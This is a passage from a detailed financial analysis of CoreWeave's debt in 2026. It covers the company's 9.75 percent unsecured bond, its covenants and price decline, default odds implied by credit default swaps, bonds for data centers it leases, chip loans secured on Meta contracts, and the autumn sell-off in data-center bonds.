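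Some of CoreWeave's subsidiaries guarantee the bonds, so bondholders can claim against them directly without waiting for cash to reach the parent. The only guarantors are wholly owned subsidiaries that also guarantee CoreWeave's revolving credit facility, a bank loan the company can draw and repay as needed. Lenders to a subsidiary that owns chips normally forbid it to guarantee the parent's other debts.

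Suppose one of these subsidiaries owes $4 billion and defaults. If its chips and contract are worth $5 billion, the lenders take $4 billion and the remaining $1 billion goes to the parent, where all of the parent's creditors can claim it. If they are worth only $3 billion, the lenders take everything and are $1 billion short. They have to accept that loss if the loan is "non-recourse", but a "recourse" loan lets them demand the missing $1 billion from the parent and compete with the bondholders for its other assets.

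Most of CoreWeave's debt is recourse debt, which is worse for bondholders than non-recourse debt. According to Protos, CoreWeave had $41.6 billion of recourse debt, including the bonds, and $5.2 billion of non-recourse debt on 30 September.

CoreWeave's debt has also grown quickly since the bond sale. The company owed $21.6 billion at the end of 2025, $35.1 billion at the end of June and $46.9 billion at the end of September. Convertible notes made up about $4.2 billion of the third-quarter increase. Most of the other $7.6 billion was probably secured borrowing, whose lenders have a claim on the pledged assets ahead of holders of the 9.75 percent bond. CoreWeave also had $16.5 billion of lease liabilities in June, mostly long-term commitments that it has to meet to keep operating.

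The new loans paid for chips that should bring in more revenue, but in a bankruptcy, the bondholders would benefit from those chips only if they were worth more than the loans.

### Ratings and promises

S&P rates CoreWeave B+, four steps below investment grade, according to ABC Money's *CoreWeave Credit Default Swaps Hit Record 1,038bp* (2026). AktienCheck's November profile of the 9.75 percent bond, *CoreWeave Anleihe* (2026), lists the bond's ratings as B from S&P, one step below the company's rating, and B1 from Moody's, equivalent to B+. S&P often rates an unsecured bond below its issuer when secured lenders would take most of the assets in a bankruptcy, which probably explains S&P's lower rating for the bond.

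The bond contract contains covenants, which are promises that restrict what CoreWeave can do while the debt is outstanding. Two limit new borrowing and the pledging of assets to other lenders. Without such limits, CoreWeave could put any amount of new debt ahead of the bonds in the order of repayment. But the contract allows what CoreWeave calls "important limitations and exceptions", and these must be generous, because CoreWeave added $11.8 billion of debt in a single quarter.

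Another covenant restricts but does not eliminate CoreWeave's right to label a subsidiary "unrestricted". The covenants do not bind an unrestricted subsidiary, so a company in trouble can sometimes move valuable assets into one and borrow against them. Existing bondholders then lose assets they had been counting on. The bond contract also limits dividends and other payments to shareholders, though CoreWeave is unlikely to pay dividends while it is losing money.

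A more valuable right lets bondholders make CoreWeave buy the bonds back at 101 percent of face value if the company is taken over in certain ways. This right was worth little in April, when the price was 102, but someone who bought at 79 in December would gain 28 percent, plus interest, from such a buyback.

CoreWeave can also repay the bonds early, but before October 2028 it would generally have to compensate bondholders for lost interest. It can repay up to 40 percent of the bonds on easier terms with money from selling shares. It has no reason to do either while the bonds trade far below face value.

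### From 102 to 79

Investors were still eager in June, when CoreWeave (2026) sold two more unsecured bonds at par, both due in July 2032. One raised $1.25 billion at 9.625 percent and the other €2 billion at 8.5 percent. The dollar bond had a slightly lower coupon than the April bond, although it would last nine months longer.

The price fell sharply in mid-October as investors grew worried about AI debt in general. By 15 October, the 9.75 percent bond yielded 15.78 percent, which implies a price just below 80. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave's High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026) put the average junk bond yield that week at 8.41 percent, which was an 18-month high but little more than half of CoreWeave's yield.

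Fund managers disagreed about whether the fall was justified. John Han of F/m Investments said he generally preferred bonds from special-purpose companies, which offered lower yields but more collateral, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Larry Holzenthaler of Catalyst Funds thought investors had gone from too optimistic to too pessimistic. The risks that suddenly worried them, such as heavy debts and chips that might soon be obsolete, had all existed in June.

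| Date (2026) | Price | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April, completion of the first sale | 100 | 9.75% |
| 16 April, sale of the extra $1 billion | 102 | 9.3% |
| 15 October | About 80 | 15.8% |
| 12 November, after the third-quarter results | 82.25 | About 15% |
| 18 November | 80.50 | 15.6% |
| 25 November | 74.23 | 17.9% |
| 1 December | 78.98 | 16.2% |

The November results helped for about a week. CoreWeave raised its revenue forecast, and its chief executive, Michael Intrator, cancelled his plan to sell shares. Asianet Newsable's *CoreWeave's Bonds Signal Cooling Investor Angst On Elevated Debt Load* reported a price of 82.25 on 12 November.

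On 24 November, all four of CoreWeave's dollar junk bonds fell to their lowest prices since they were issued. They had a combined face value of $7.75 billion but were worth about $6 billion, according to AktienCheck's *CoreWeave Aktie*. The 9.75 percent bond fell again the next day, to 74.23. It had recovered to 78.98 by 1 December, according to AktienCheck's *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*, which took the price from a single data provider.

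The recovery did not last. On 4 December, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running about 20 percent below its internal target for the quarter. CoreWeave's 2031 bonds fell to new lows and at times yielded close to 18 percent, according to a second AktienCheck article, *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*. A day earlier, lenders had competed for a share of a $4.35 billion CoreWeave loan that was secured on chips for Meta's contract and priced at about three percentage points above the benchmark rate.

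### What a buyer at 102 has lost

An investor who bought $1 million of face value on 16 April paid $1,020,000, plus about $1,900 for a week of accrued interest. CoreWeave made the first interest payment, about $45,200, on 1 October. On 1 December the bonds were worth $789,800, plus $16,250 of interest accrued since October.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Paid in April | $1,021,900 |
| Interest received on 1 October | $45,200 |
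| Value on 1 December, with interest built up since October | $806,050 |
| Loss | $170,650 |

The loss is about 17 percent in less than eight months. The price had fallen by almost 23 percent, and interest offset roughly a quarter of that drop.

Investors who have not sold can still earn the 9.3 percent a year they expected in April, because CoreWeave still owes them every payment. But even a very late default would be expensive for them. Suppose CoreWeave pays all the interest until October 2031, then fails to repay the principal, and the bondholders eventually recover 40 cents on the dollar. The April buyer would have received about $933,000 over more than five years, less than they paid.

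Someone who bought at the low of 74.23 is in a much better position. With the same 40 percent recovery, they would break even if CoreWeave paid interest until about the middle of 2030.

One such late buyer is Brian Venturo, CoreWeave's co-founder and chief strategy officer. In November he announced that he had bought $30 million of the 9.75 percent bonds with his own money and would hold them to maturity. ABC Money's *CoreWeave bond purchase* (2026) compares this with the more than $1.2 billion of CoreWeave shares he has sold since the company went public in March 2025. He has therefore put at most 2.5 percent of those proceeds into the bonds. His purchase is also a fairly narrow bet that CoreWeave will repay its debt, which it could do even if its shares stayed far below their old price.

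### How likely is a default?

The price of a five-year credit default swap on CoreWeave reached 1,314 basis points on 25 November, a record according to Prior (2026) in the Foreign Policy Journal. At that price, insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt costs $1,314,000 a year. AktienCheck's *KI-Schulden* (2026) cites an estimate, attributed to Reuters and the data site ROIC, that this price implies a 68 percent chance of default within five years.

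The estimate depends on how much creditors would recover. If the recovery rate is 40 percent, a common assumption for unsecured bonds, the seller of the swap pays out 60 cents per insured dollar after a default. The seller collects 13.14 cents a year until then. Fees and payouts balance on average if the annual default rate, h, satisfies:

h × (1 − 0.40) = 0.1314, so h = 0.219

At a constant default rate of 21.9 percent a year, the chance that CoreWeave gets through five years without defaulting is e^(−5 × 0.219), or about 33 percent, which leaves a 67 percent chance of default. The published 68 percent probably comes from a more detailed version of the same calculation.

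A different recovery rate changes the answer a lot:

| Assumed recovery after default | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|
| 20% | 56% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 60% | 81% |

CoreWeave's bondholders might well recover less than 40 percent, because secured lenders have first claim on so many of the chips. In that case, the same swap price would imply a lower chance of default but a larger loss if it happened.

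These numbers overstate the probability of default that sellers of swaps have in mind, because sellers want to be paid for taking the risk as well as for the losses they expect on average. The annual rate of 21.9 percent is more than twice the historical default rate of companies in Moody's lowest rating group, and CoreWeave's bond is rated well above that group.

Few people trade these swaps, so a few deals can also move the price. On 15 October, CoreWeave's swap was at 1,038 basis points around midday in one set of figures and peaked at 1,194.5 in Bloomberg's data. If bondholders recover 40 percent in a default, those prices imply a 58 and 63 percent chance of default, respectively.

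In late November, gamblers on the prediction market Polymarket gave CoreWeave an 18 percent chance of bankruptcy by 2027 and 28 percent by 2029, Protos reported. Those odds should be lower than the swap's because they cover a shorter period and exclude missed payments that don't end in bankruptcy. They come from another small market and aren't necessarily more accurate, but they suggest that not everyone put the chance of default at 68 percent.

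### The case against CoreWeave

CoreWeave's operating income was $207 million in the third quarter of 2026, less than 25% of its $846 million net interest expense, and the company lost $709 million overall. It expects to owe $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion in interest in the fourth quarter.

Revenue growth alone will not raise CoreWeave's operating income enough to cover its interest. The company expects to end 2026 with annualized revenue of $20 billion to $21 billion, while interest at the fourth-quarter rate would come to about $4.4 billion a year. To cover that, it would need an operating margin of about 21 percent. Its margin was 6 percent in the third quarter, or 10 percent before share-based pay and some other costs.

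CoreWeave also spends far more than it takes in. In the first nine months of 2026, its capital spending was $23.6 billion and its operations brought in $5.6 billion. It covered the $18 billion difference mainly by borrowing. At the end of September, it had $87.4 billion of liabilities and $4 billion of shareholders' equity, which leaves little to absorb losses before creditors bear them.

The short seller Jim Chanos, who profits when the shares he bets against fall, argues that CoreWeave earns too little on the money invested in it. He estimates its annual pre-tax return at only 2 to 3 percent, according to International Business Times Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). CoreWeave's own figures imply a return of about 3 percent. Its adjusted operating income was $379 million in the third quarter, or about $1.5 billion a year, on about $51 billion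 of debt and equity. At that return, borrowing at 9 percent to expand would increase its losses.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to CoreWeave, because part of the $51 billion paid for equipment that is not yet generating revenue. Agrawal said about $9 billion of infrastructure was still under construction.

### Management's reply

Intrator told staff in an October memo that contracted orders more than covered all of CoreWeave's debt, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave CDS spreads exceeded 1,000 bps*. The backlog of contracted revenue was $132.5 billion at the end of September, 2.8 times the debt. Deutsche Bank estimated in October that about two-thirds of the backlog came from investment-grade customers, such as Microsoft and Meta.

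But the backlog is better evidence that customers want the service than that the 9.75 percent bondholders will be repaid. CoreWeave still has to spend a lot of money to earn that revenue, including buying many of the chips, renting space for them and paying for electricity. It also has to deliver the computing capacity, and a customer may owe nothing for a data center that isn't ready. Where CoreWeave has borrowed against a contract, that customer's money goes first to the secured lenders.

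Higher prices help the bondholders more directly. CoreWeave raised prices 25 percent in July and another 10 percent later in the quarter. Agrawal said customers were renewing contracts for older chips at 30 to 50 percent above the original prices. About 130,000 chips are up for renewal in 2027, and he thought they could bring in about $4 billion a year, or roughly $31,000 per chip.

These renewals matter because the two sides disagree mostly about how long chips stay useful. Before interest, tax, depreciation and certain other costs, CoreWeave earned $2.26 billion in the third quarter, 2.7 times its interest. Most of the difference between that and the $207 million of operating income is depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment wearing out or becoming obsolete. If the chips still earn well after CoreWeave has repaid the loans it used to buy them, the company is healthier than its operating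 income suggests. But if it soon has to replace them, the depreciation is a real cost and the business does not yet cover its interest.

So far the evidence on this point favors CoreWeave. Fortune (2026) reported in August that even CoreWeave's older chips were renting at prices last seen years before. But customers were paying those prices during a shortage of computing power, and several more generations of chips will probably have appeared by the time the bond matures in 2031.

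Agrawal also said that a typical new five-year contract, followed by a one-year renewal, would return more than 30 percent a year before the cost of borrowing. His figure is for a sample contract at current prices, while Chanos's 2 to 3 percent is for the whole company, including older contracts and unfinished sites. If Agrawal is right, CoreWeave's overall return should rise quickly as new contracts begin.

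Intrator gave a similar reason for not buying back CoreWeave's bonds, saying that the money would earn more in the business. At 79 cents on the dollar, every $100 million spent on buybacks would retire about $127 million of debt and save more than $12 million a year in interest. Intrator may be right about the return, but CoreWeave also needs nearly all its cash for construction.

### No more junk bonds for now

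CoreWeave responded most directly to worried bondholders by deciding to stop selling unsecured debt. Agrawal said the company did not intend to issue any more at the parent level through 2027 at current yields (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). At 16 percent, another $1 billion would cost $160 million a year in interest, so CoreWeave was giving up a source of money it could hardly afford to use. The statement leaves it free to sell unsecured debt again if yields fall far enough.

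CoreWeave plans to rely on its customers instead. It expected about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits from them by early 2027, and it could draw about $5 billion more from loans it had already arranged. It needs money quickly, because its forecast of $37 billion to $39 billion of capital spending for 2026 implies roughly $13 billion to $15 billion in the fourth quarter.

Customer prepayments carry no coupon, but they reduce what CoreWeave collects later, when it still has to provide the computing and pay interest on its loans.

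Agrawal expected CoreWeave to need less than $5 billion of additional parent-level funding to deliver its existing backlog through 2027, assuming no new contracts. Dina described the $5 billion as debt and MarketBeat as capital, which could include new shares. CoreWeave has a program to sell up to 35 million shares, but at $44 each they would raise only about $1.5 billion.

The 9.75 percent bondholders gain from this plan if fewer unsecured creditors compete with them in a bankruptcy, but lose if CoreWeave replaces junk bonds with secured loans, because the secured lenders would be paid first from the chips and contracts. The cheaper secured loans are compared with junk bonds, the more reason CoreWeave has to pledge as many assets as it can.

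CoreWeave expects to make an adjusted profit in the first half of 2028, about two years before its older junk bonds start to mature. Those bonds total $3.75 billion and mature in June 2030 and February 2031. CoreWeave has to repay or refinance them before it owes the principal on the $2.75 billion of bonds that mature in October 2031.

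## Data centers leased to CoreWeave and loans secured on its contracts

In June 2026, CoreWeave sold unsecured bonds at 9.625 percent, while a landlord building a data center for it in North Dakota borrowed at 7 percent. The landlord will repay its bonds out of CoreWeave's rent, so those bondholders would also suffer if CoreWeave failed. But they have a claim on the building, and CoreWeave can't serve its customers without buildings. A bankrupt American company can stop paying its unsecured bondholders while it reorganizes, but it generally has to keep paying rent on buildings it wants to go on using. In March, lenders with a claim on CoreWeave's chips and its contract with Meta had charged about 5.9 percent.

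### Buildings with only CoreWeave behind the rent

The North Dakota landlord is Applied Digital, which has leased all 400 megawatts of its campus in Ellendale to CoreWeave. The leases should bring in about $11 billion, according to Investing.com's *Applied Digital subsidiary prices $2.35 billion notes offering*. In November 2025, an Applied Digital subsidiary sold $2.35 billion of secured bonds to help pay for the second and third buildings. Lowenstein Sandler, its law firm, gives the coupon as 9.25 percent and the price as 97, which works out to a yield of about 10 percent. By then, Applied Digital had delivered only the first 50 megawatts.

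In June, Applied Digital sold $1.59 billion of the 7 percent bond at par, through another subsidiary, to finance the fourth building (Applied Digital, 2026). The two bonds financed different buildings, although *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026) treats them as debt for the same project. Applied Digital is the borrower on both. Its borrowing costs had already fallen a long way by March, when it sold a bond for another campus, with its own lease, at a yield of about 7.2 percent (Applied Digital, 2026). Some of the improvement therefore probably came from investors growing more comfortable with the landlord and with data-center bonds in general.

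Prime Data Centers, another developer, borrowed $900 million at about the same time for a building in Elk Grove Village, near Chicago. CoreWeave is reportedly the tenant, although Cahill, which worked on the sale, does not name one (Cahill, 2026). The coupon was 7.5 percent, half a percentage point higher than the Ellendale coupon. Prime will use the money to repay older debt and cover the remaining construction costs.

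By September, investors wanted much higher yields. An affiliate of the investment firm Blue Owl and two partners sold $1.1 billion of five-year bonds for a site near Richmond, Virginia, at a yield of 9.25 percent, as 赵 reported in *AI算力融资正被重新定价*. CoreWeave has leased all 76 megawatts for 15 years for $2.94 billion, an average of $196 million a year. The bonds sold at 98.5 percent of face value, which implies a coupon of about 8.9 percent and yearly interest of about $98 million, half the average rent. S&P still rated them BB-, three steps below investment grade, and named reliance on a single junk-rated tenant as a key risk.

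| Project | Date of sale | Amount | Yield at sale | Debt per megawatt | Progress at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellendale, buildings 2 and 3 | November 2025 | $2.35 billion | About 10% | $9.4 million | First 50 megawatts of the campus delivered |
| Indiana, with Google's backing | April 2026 | $5.7 billion | 6.25% | $13.3 million | First hall due in July 2027 |
| Ellendale, building 4 | June 2026 | $1.59 billion | 7% | $10.6 million | Campus partly open |
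| Elk Grove Village | June 2026 | $900 million | 7.5% (coupon) | Not public | Construction partly paid for |
| Virginia | September 2026 | $1.1 billion | 9.25% | $14.5 million | Opening due in 2027 or 2028 |

The three most recent CoreWeave landlords all have bonds due in 2031, when CoreWeave must repay or refinance $4.5 billion of junk bonds. If lenders no longer trust CoreWeave to repay its debts by then, both it and its landlords will have trouble refinancing.

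### How much Google's promise saved in Indiana

The debt sold for the fourth Ellendale building is the closest comparison for Indiana's, because the two sales were less than two months apart. Their interest rates differed by 0.75 percentage points, which would come to about $43 million a year on Indiana's $5.7 billion.

Part of the gap may come from the difference in dates. CoreWeave's unsecured borrowing costs rose by about a third of a percentage point between April and June, although the June bonds also had a slightly longer term. If yields on bonds for data centers leased to CoreWeave had risen by as much, the gap in April would have been only about 0.4 points.

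Other differences suggest that Google's promise was worth more than that. Applied Digital borrowed less per megawatt and already had part of its campus open. It also promised to give its subsidiary whatever money the subsidiary needed to finish the fourth building on time, though its ability to do so depends on its own finances. Indiana's two completion guarantees are capped at $100 million each. If Google had backed its tenant, the Ellendale bond might well have paid less than 6.25 percent.

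These comparisons change the tenant as well as the guarantor. CoreWeave is a junk-rated company with several billion dollars of revenue a year, and Fluidstack has no rating. Investors would probably have charged more to lend against rent from Fluidstack alone than against rent from CoreWeave. Even an accurate estimate of the gap would therefore understate how much Google's backing helped Meridian Arc, by an amount that can't be worked out from the bonds in the table.

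CoreWeave's rent supports both the Ellendale and Elk Grove Village bonds, so something else about the owners, buildings or contracts must explain the half-point difference between them. This is also a reason not to read too much into small gaps. Cahill describes the Elk Grove bonds as senior but does not say whether they are secured.

The Virginia bonds paid three percentage points more than the Indiana bonds. S&P and Fitch rated them only one step lower, and the Virginia site was due to open at around the same time as the Indiana site or somewhat later. According to 赵, the Virginia bonds' yield was about 2.7 points above the average for bonds with the same rating. That puts the average at roughly 6.55 percent, only 0.3 points above what the Indiana bonds had paid in April. Neither the lower rating nor a general rise in junk yields can explain most of the difference.

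But investors had also become warier of AI debt. QTS's August bond for a site tied to Microsoft yielded 7.23 percent, two percentage points less than the Virginia bond. That gap is a better measure of the value of a hyperscaler's support in the autumn than the three-point gap between the Virginia and Indiana bonds. It is still a generous estimate, because the QTS bond had an investment-grade rating and the Virginia building was unfinished. James Martin, a credit strategist at the bank SMBC, said in October that investors preferred data centers closer to completion and wanted more compensation for the others, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL.

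A strong backer seems to have become more valuable as investors lost confidence in CoreWeave. In June, investors asked for only a modest premium to rely on CoreWeave's rent. Three months later, they put much less value on its promise to pay rent for 15 years.

### Following Meta's money through the $8.5 billion loan

CoreWeave's landlords own the buildings, but most of the money in an AI data center goes into the chips, which CoreWeave pays for with delayed-draw term loans. The largest, an $8.5 billion loan from March 2026, is backed by contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026).

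The borrower is a separate subsidiary, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII, and the lenders have a claim on nearly everything it owns. According to a company filing (CoreWeave, 2026), the subsidiary can draw money until June 2027 and must repay it all by 31 March 2032. At first it could borrow only about $7.5 billion, with the rest available once the equipment was running reliably. It pays either a fixed rate of about 5.9 percent or 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight loans secured on Treasury bonds. Moody's rated the loan A3, seven steps above its B1 rating on CoreWeave's 9.75 percent bond.

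*Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong*, an investment newsletter, traces the order of payments in the loan contract:

1. Meta pays the subsidiary for computing capacity.
2. The subsidiary pays its running costs.
3. The lenders receive their interest, then that period's installment of principal.
4. The subsidiary fills its reserve accounts, including one for power costs.
5. CoreWeave may take what is left, if the subsidiary meets certain conditions.

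Contracts of this kind are usually "take-or-pay", so the customer pays for the capacity it has reserved whether or not it uses it. The lenders therefore run little risk from a fall in Meta's demand. They run more risk from CoreWeave's performance, because Meta can pay less if the chips are out of service for too long. The rating agency DBRS considered the required level of service "highly achievable".

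They also get their principal back gradually, with the average dollar outstanding for 3.14 years. That makes it easy to estimate the total interest. If the subsidiary drew the full amount at 5.9 percent, it would owe, in billions of dollars:

8.5 × 3.14 × 0.059 ≈ 1.6

Principal and interest would total about $10.1 billion, a little over half of the $19 billion in contracts. The other $8.9 billion would have to cover running costs before CoreWeave could take any surplus. Gradual repayment also protects the lenders from the chips' falling value, because they should get most of their money back before the chips are six years old. Indiana's bondholders will still be owed most of their money when the bond matures.

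CoreWeave can take money out of the subsidiary only when the subsidiary's reserves are full and its projected income is at least 1.2 times its debt payments. Suppose the lenders are due $100 million of interest and principal. If the subsidiary has $125 million left after running costs, it can pass the extra $25 million to CoreWeave once its reserves are full. If it has only $117 million and expects no improvement, it still pays the lenders in full but must keep the other $17 million. Below $115 million, it breaks the terms of the loan, though CoreWeave could then add its own cash to prevent a default. This lower limit takes effect by the middle of 2027.

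The loan may have little margin above the limits. DBRS calculated a ratio of 1.20 for the loan, which is the level at which payments to CoreWeave can begin. If the ratio averaged 1.20 over the life of the loan, about $2 billion would be left for CoreWeave.

### If CoreWeave fails and Meta still needs the chips

CoreWeave has guaranteed the $8.5 billion loan only against specific "bad acts" such as fraud, taking the lenders' collateral or putting the subsidiary into bankruptcy. Otherwise the loan is non-recourse. According to *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong*, CoreWeave can default on its own debts without immediately causing a default on this loan.

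If CoreWeave went bankrupt, the loan contract would bar the subsidiary from paying its parent. Meta would keep paying, the lenders would keep collecting, and any surplus would build up in the subsidiary. CoreWeave's unsecured bondholders would lose access to that surplus while they were trying to recover their money.

The lenders would still need somebody to run the chips. CoreWeave's employees and software do that now, and bankruptcy courts usually let a company keep operating while it reorganizes. Meta's payments could fund this, because running costs are paid before interest. If CoreWeave shut down completely, the lenders could seize the subsidiary's shares, which would keep the chips and the Meta contract together. They could then hire another operator, but CoreWeave's filing does not name one, and a handover could take long enough for Meta to cancel. The lenders would then have to rent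 the chips to somebody else or sell them.

The lenders would also need the buildings to stay open. Proximo's *CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VII, LLC* lists four sites for the loan, including the two Ellendale buildings that Applied Digital had financed at 10 percent. Applied Digital's bondholders have no claim on Meta, but the lenders would have a strong reason to see that the rent was paid, because the chips in those buildings earn nothing if CoreWeave loses the lease.

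### The price of a weaker customer

CoreWeave's other chip loans show how much of the low rate in March was due to Meta.

| Date of loan | Amount | Contracts behind it | Rating | Points above SOFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $2.6 billion | OpenAI | Not given | 4.00 |
| March 2026 | $8.5 billion | Meta | A3 / A (low) | 2.25 |
| May 2026 | $3.1 billion | Two customers without investment-grade ratings | Ba2 / BB+ | 4.50 |
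| August 2026 | $2.6 billion | Several customers, for about three years | Ba2 / BB+ | 5.50 |
| December 2026 | $4.35 billion | Meta | Investment grade | 3.00 |

Pulse 2.0's *CoreWeave* gives the interest on the 2025 loan, and CoreWeave announced the terms of the May loan. *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong* identifies the May loan's two customers as OpenAI and Cohere, another AI developer.

Friedman, in *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt*, compares the March and May loans. They had the same lead banks, similar chips and a similar structure, but CoreWeave paid 2.25 points more in May, even though it guaranteed that loan itself, which should have made it cheaper. Friedman concludes that lenders are mainly judging whether the customer will pay, and that the chips only limit their losses if it doesn't. He accepts that the change of customer may not explain the whole gap, because the two loans went to different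 kinds of investor. But the rating also dropped five steps on Moody's scale when the customer changed, which would be unlikely if the chips were the main security.

The August loan carries a different risk because it lasts about five years, while the contracts behind it average only three. CoreWeave will have to renew them or find other customers before it has repaid the lenders. CoreWeave presented the mismatch as a sign of confidence in long-term demand for Nvidia's chips. The lenders charged one percentage point more than in May for a loan with the same ratings. Part of the increase was probably due to the need to renew or replace contracts in 2029, though the two loans also relied on different customers. CoreWeave accepted the higher cost partly because shorter contracts often pay more for each chip.

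Luke Yang, the Morningstar analyst who worried about CoreWeave's interest costs, told Fortune in April that he expected more neoclouds to get investment-grade loans by signing take-or-pay contracts with strong customers. CoreWeave got another such loan in December, in much worse conditions.

CoreWeave's new $4.35 billion loan, also secured on chips for Meta, attracted more than $10 billion of orders. The banks first offered interest of 3.25 percentage points above the benchmark but were able to cut the margin to 3 points, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026). The Business Times' *CoreWeave kicks off sale of US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta* reported that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds due in 2032 were yielding about 16.7 percent when the loan sale began. In early discussions, investors had expected the loan to yield 7 to 7.5 percent.

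Between March and December, the premium on a Meta-backed loan rose by only 0.75 points, while the yield on the 9.75 percent bond had risen by about seven points since April. Existing chip loans also traded at around face value in late November, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave’s banks to sell US$4.5 billion Meta-tied loan next week*, while one of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded 18 percent. Investors who thought CoreWeave might well default still expected Meta to pay for its chips.

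### What the secured loans leave for unsecured bondholders

Unsecured bondholders would most like to rely on the same contracts that make these loans so cheap, but in some circumstances none of Meta's money would reach them.

*Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong* argues that CoreWeave could stop receiving income from its Meta contract without any default on the March loan. If CoreWeave breaches the contract seriously enough to give either side the right to end it, all surplus cash stays in the subsidiary, even if nobody uses that right. Frequent chip failures could therefore cut off CoreWeave's income while the lenders lost nothing. The newsletter recommends betting against CoreWeave's unsecured debt for this reason, so it has an interest in the argument. It also can't show how likely such a breach is, because CoreWeave removed the required service levels from the published contract.

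According to the newsletter, CoreWeave's efforts to depend less on Microsoft, which provided two-thirds of its revenue in 2025, create a similar problem for bondholders. CoreWeave could end up with a safer mix of customers but less money that it can freely use, because Meta's and OpenAI's payments go to subsidiaries that have to pay their lenders first. The effect may be smaller than the newsletter suggests, because CoreWeave may already have pledged much of its Microsoft business. It has not disclosed how much.

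Money can also flow from CoreWeave to the subsidiaries when a project is late. CoreWeave's loan for its OpenAI contract includes a test of whether income covers the debt payments. After deliveries fell behind schedule, the lenders agreed to postpone the first test until October 2027. CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026) also let the company fix shortfalls by putting in more cash, as often as it liked, until late October 2026. That cash keeps a delayed project going but is no longer available to unsecured creditors.

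CoreWeave has a good answer to much of this: without the loans, the bondholders would not have the income from these contracts. In March, CoreWeave said the loan provided the money it needed to deliver services it had already sold. If it couldn't buy the chips, Meta would not pay, and there would be no surplus. Borrowing the full $8.5 billion at 9.75 percent instead would have cost about $327 million more a year, and the new lenders would have competed directly with existing unsecured bondholders.

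The estimated $2 billion surplus would average about $330 million a year over six years. That is more than the $268 million in yearly interest on the entire 9.75 percent bond, although CoreWeave has many other debts to pay from the same income. The May loan is riskier for unsecured bondholders than the March one because CoreWeave's guarantee makes it a recourse loan.

Even a loan without such a guarantee can put bondholders' money at risk, because lenders rarely finance an entire project. Under CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), the May loan will fund "portions" of the equipment. CoreWeave has to provide the rest, some of which may come from unsecured bonds. If lenders provide $8 billion for a $10 billion project and CoreWeave provides $2 billion, a fall in the project's value to $8 billion would wipe out CoreWeave's contribution, while the lenders could still recover everything.

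The benefit to unsecured bondholders therefore depends on how much the chips earn beyond their running costs and loan payments, and when they earn it. The March loan should be mostly repaid by October 2031, when the 9.75 percent bond matures, but the loan's final payment is not due until six months later. The December loan lasts until late 2032. CoreWeave will have to repay the bondholders while it still owes money on some of the chips it bought for Meta.

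## The autumn 2026 sell-off across data-center bonds

In the autumn of 2026, investors sold almost every kind of data-center bond, including some backed by rent from Microsoft, Meta or Nvidia. The sell-off was the first serious test of the contracts behind these bonds, because in April investors had demanded similar interest rates on bonds with very different protections. But US government bonds also fell, so some of the losses had nothing to do with AI.

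### Prices in October and November

The Financial Times published prices for several of the bonds in mid-October. *AI debt faces pressure as Democrats prepare to take over Congress*, a Reuters report published by CNA, gives a November price for the bond behind Helios, a campus that Galaxy Digital is financing and CoreWeave rents.

| Bond | Company behind the payments | Date of sale | Price when sold | Autumn price |
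|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hut 8, Louisiana | Fluidstack, with Google's support | April 2026 | About 100 | About 94 |
| Hut 8, Texas | Nvidia | June 2026 | About 100 | About 92 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | October 2025 | About 100 | Just under 92 |
| Galaxy Helios | CoreWeave | July 2026 | About 100 | 89.25 (5 November) |
| QTS, Georgia | Microsoft | August 2026 | About 100 | Below 88 |
| CoreWeave, 9.75 percent unsecured | CoreWeave | April 2026 | 100 and 102 | Below 80 |
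| Meridian Arc, Indiana | Fluidstack, with Google's support | April 2026 | 100 | No reliable quotation found |

Most of the issue prices are approximate, because borrowers usually set the coupon so that a new bond sells close to par. The Texas bond is presumably the one for Hut 8's Beacon Point campus.

The tenant's credit quality alone does not seem to explain which bonds fell most. QTS has Microsoft as a tenant and an investment-grade rating, yet its bond lost more than 12 percent in about two months. Galaxy's bond, rated B+ and dependent on CoreWeave, had lost less than 11 percent by early November.

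### The missing price for Indiana

We found no reliable price for Meridian Arc's Indiana bond between October and December. The Reuters articles that track individual data-center bonds through the sell-off give prices for several similar bonds, but not for this one.

The last good evidence is from July. A list of holdings on the data site Stock Alarm shows that HYS, an index fund run by the investment firm PIMCO, valued its Indiana bonds at $4.46 million, against a face value of about $4.5 million. That is about 99 cents on the dollar, or a yield of roughly 6.5 percent, so the bonds had lost almost no value in their first three months.

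Other bonds can't substitute for the missing data on the Indiana bond. Hut 8's Louisiana bond has the same tenant and guarantor but very different terms. Among bonds with maturities closer to the Indiana bond's, the extra yield investors demanded rose by very different amounts across projects. PIMCO's later valuations of the Indiana bond would be a better guide than any comparison.

### How much of the loss came from Treasury yields

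Investors were losing money on US government debt at the same time. The ten-year Treasury yield reached 5.36 percent in early October, the highest since 2002, according to The Daily Upside's *Brisk $39 Billion Treasury Auction Offers Bond Market Breather*. Inflation was high, and in September the Federal Reserve had raised its interest rate for the first time since 2023. Higher Treasury yields push down the prices of company bonds too.

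A bond's duration is roughly the percentage of its price that it loses when its yield rises by one percentage point. For a five-year bond like CoreWeave's, duration is a little under 4. For Meta's Hyperion bond, which the borrower repays gradually until 2049, it is about 9, assuming fairly level payments.

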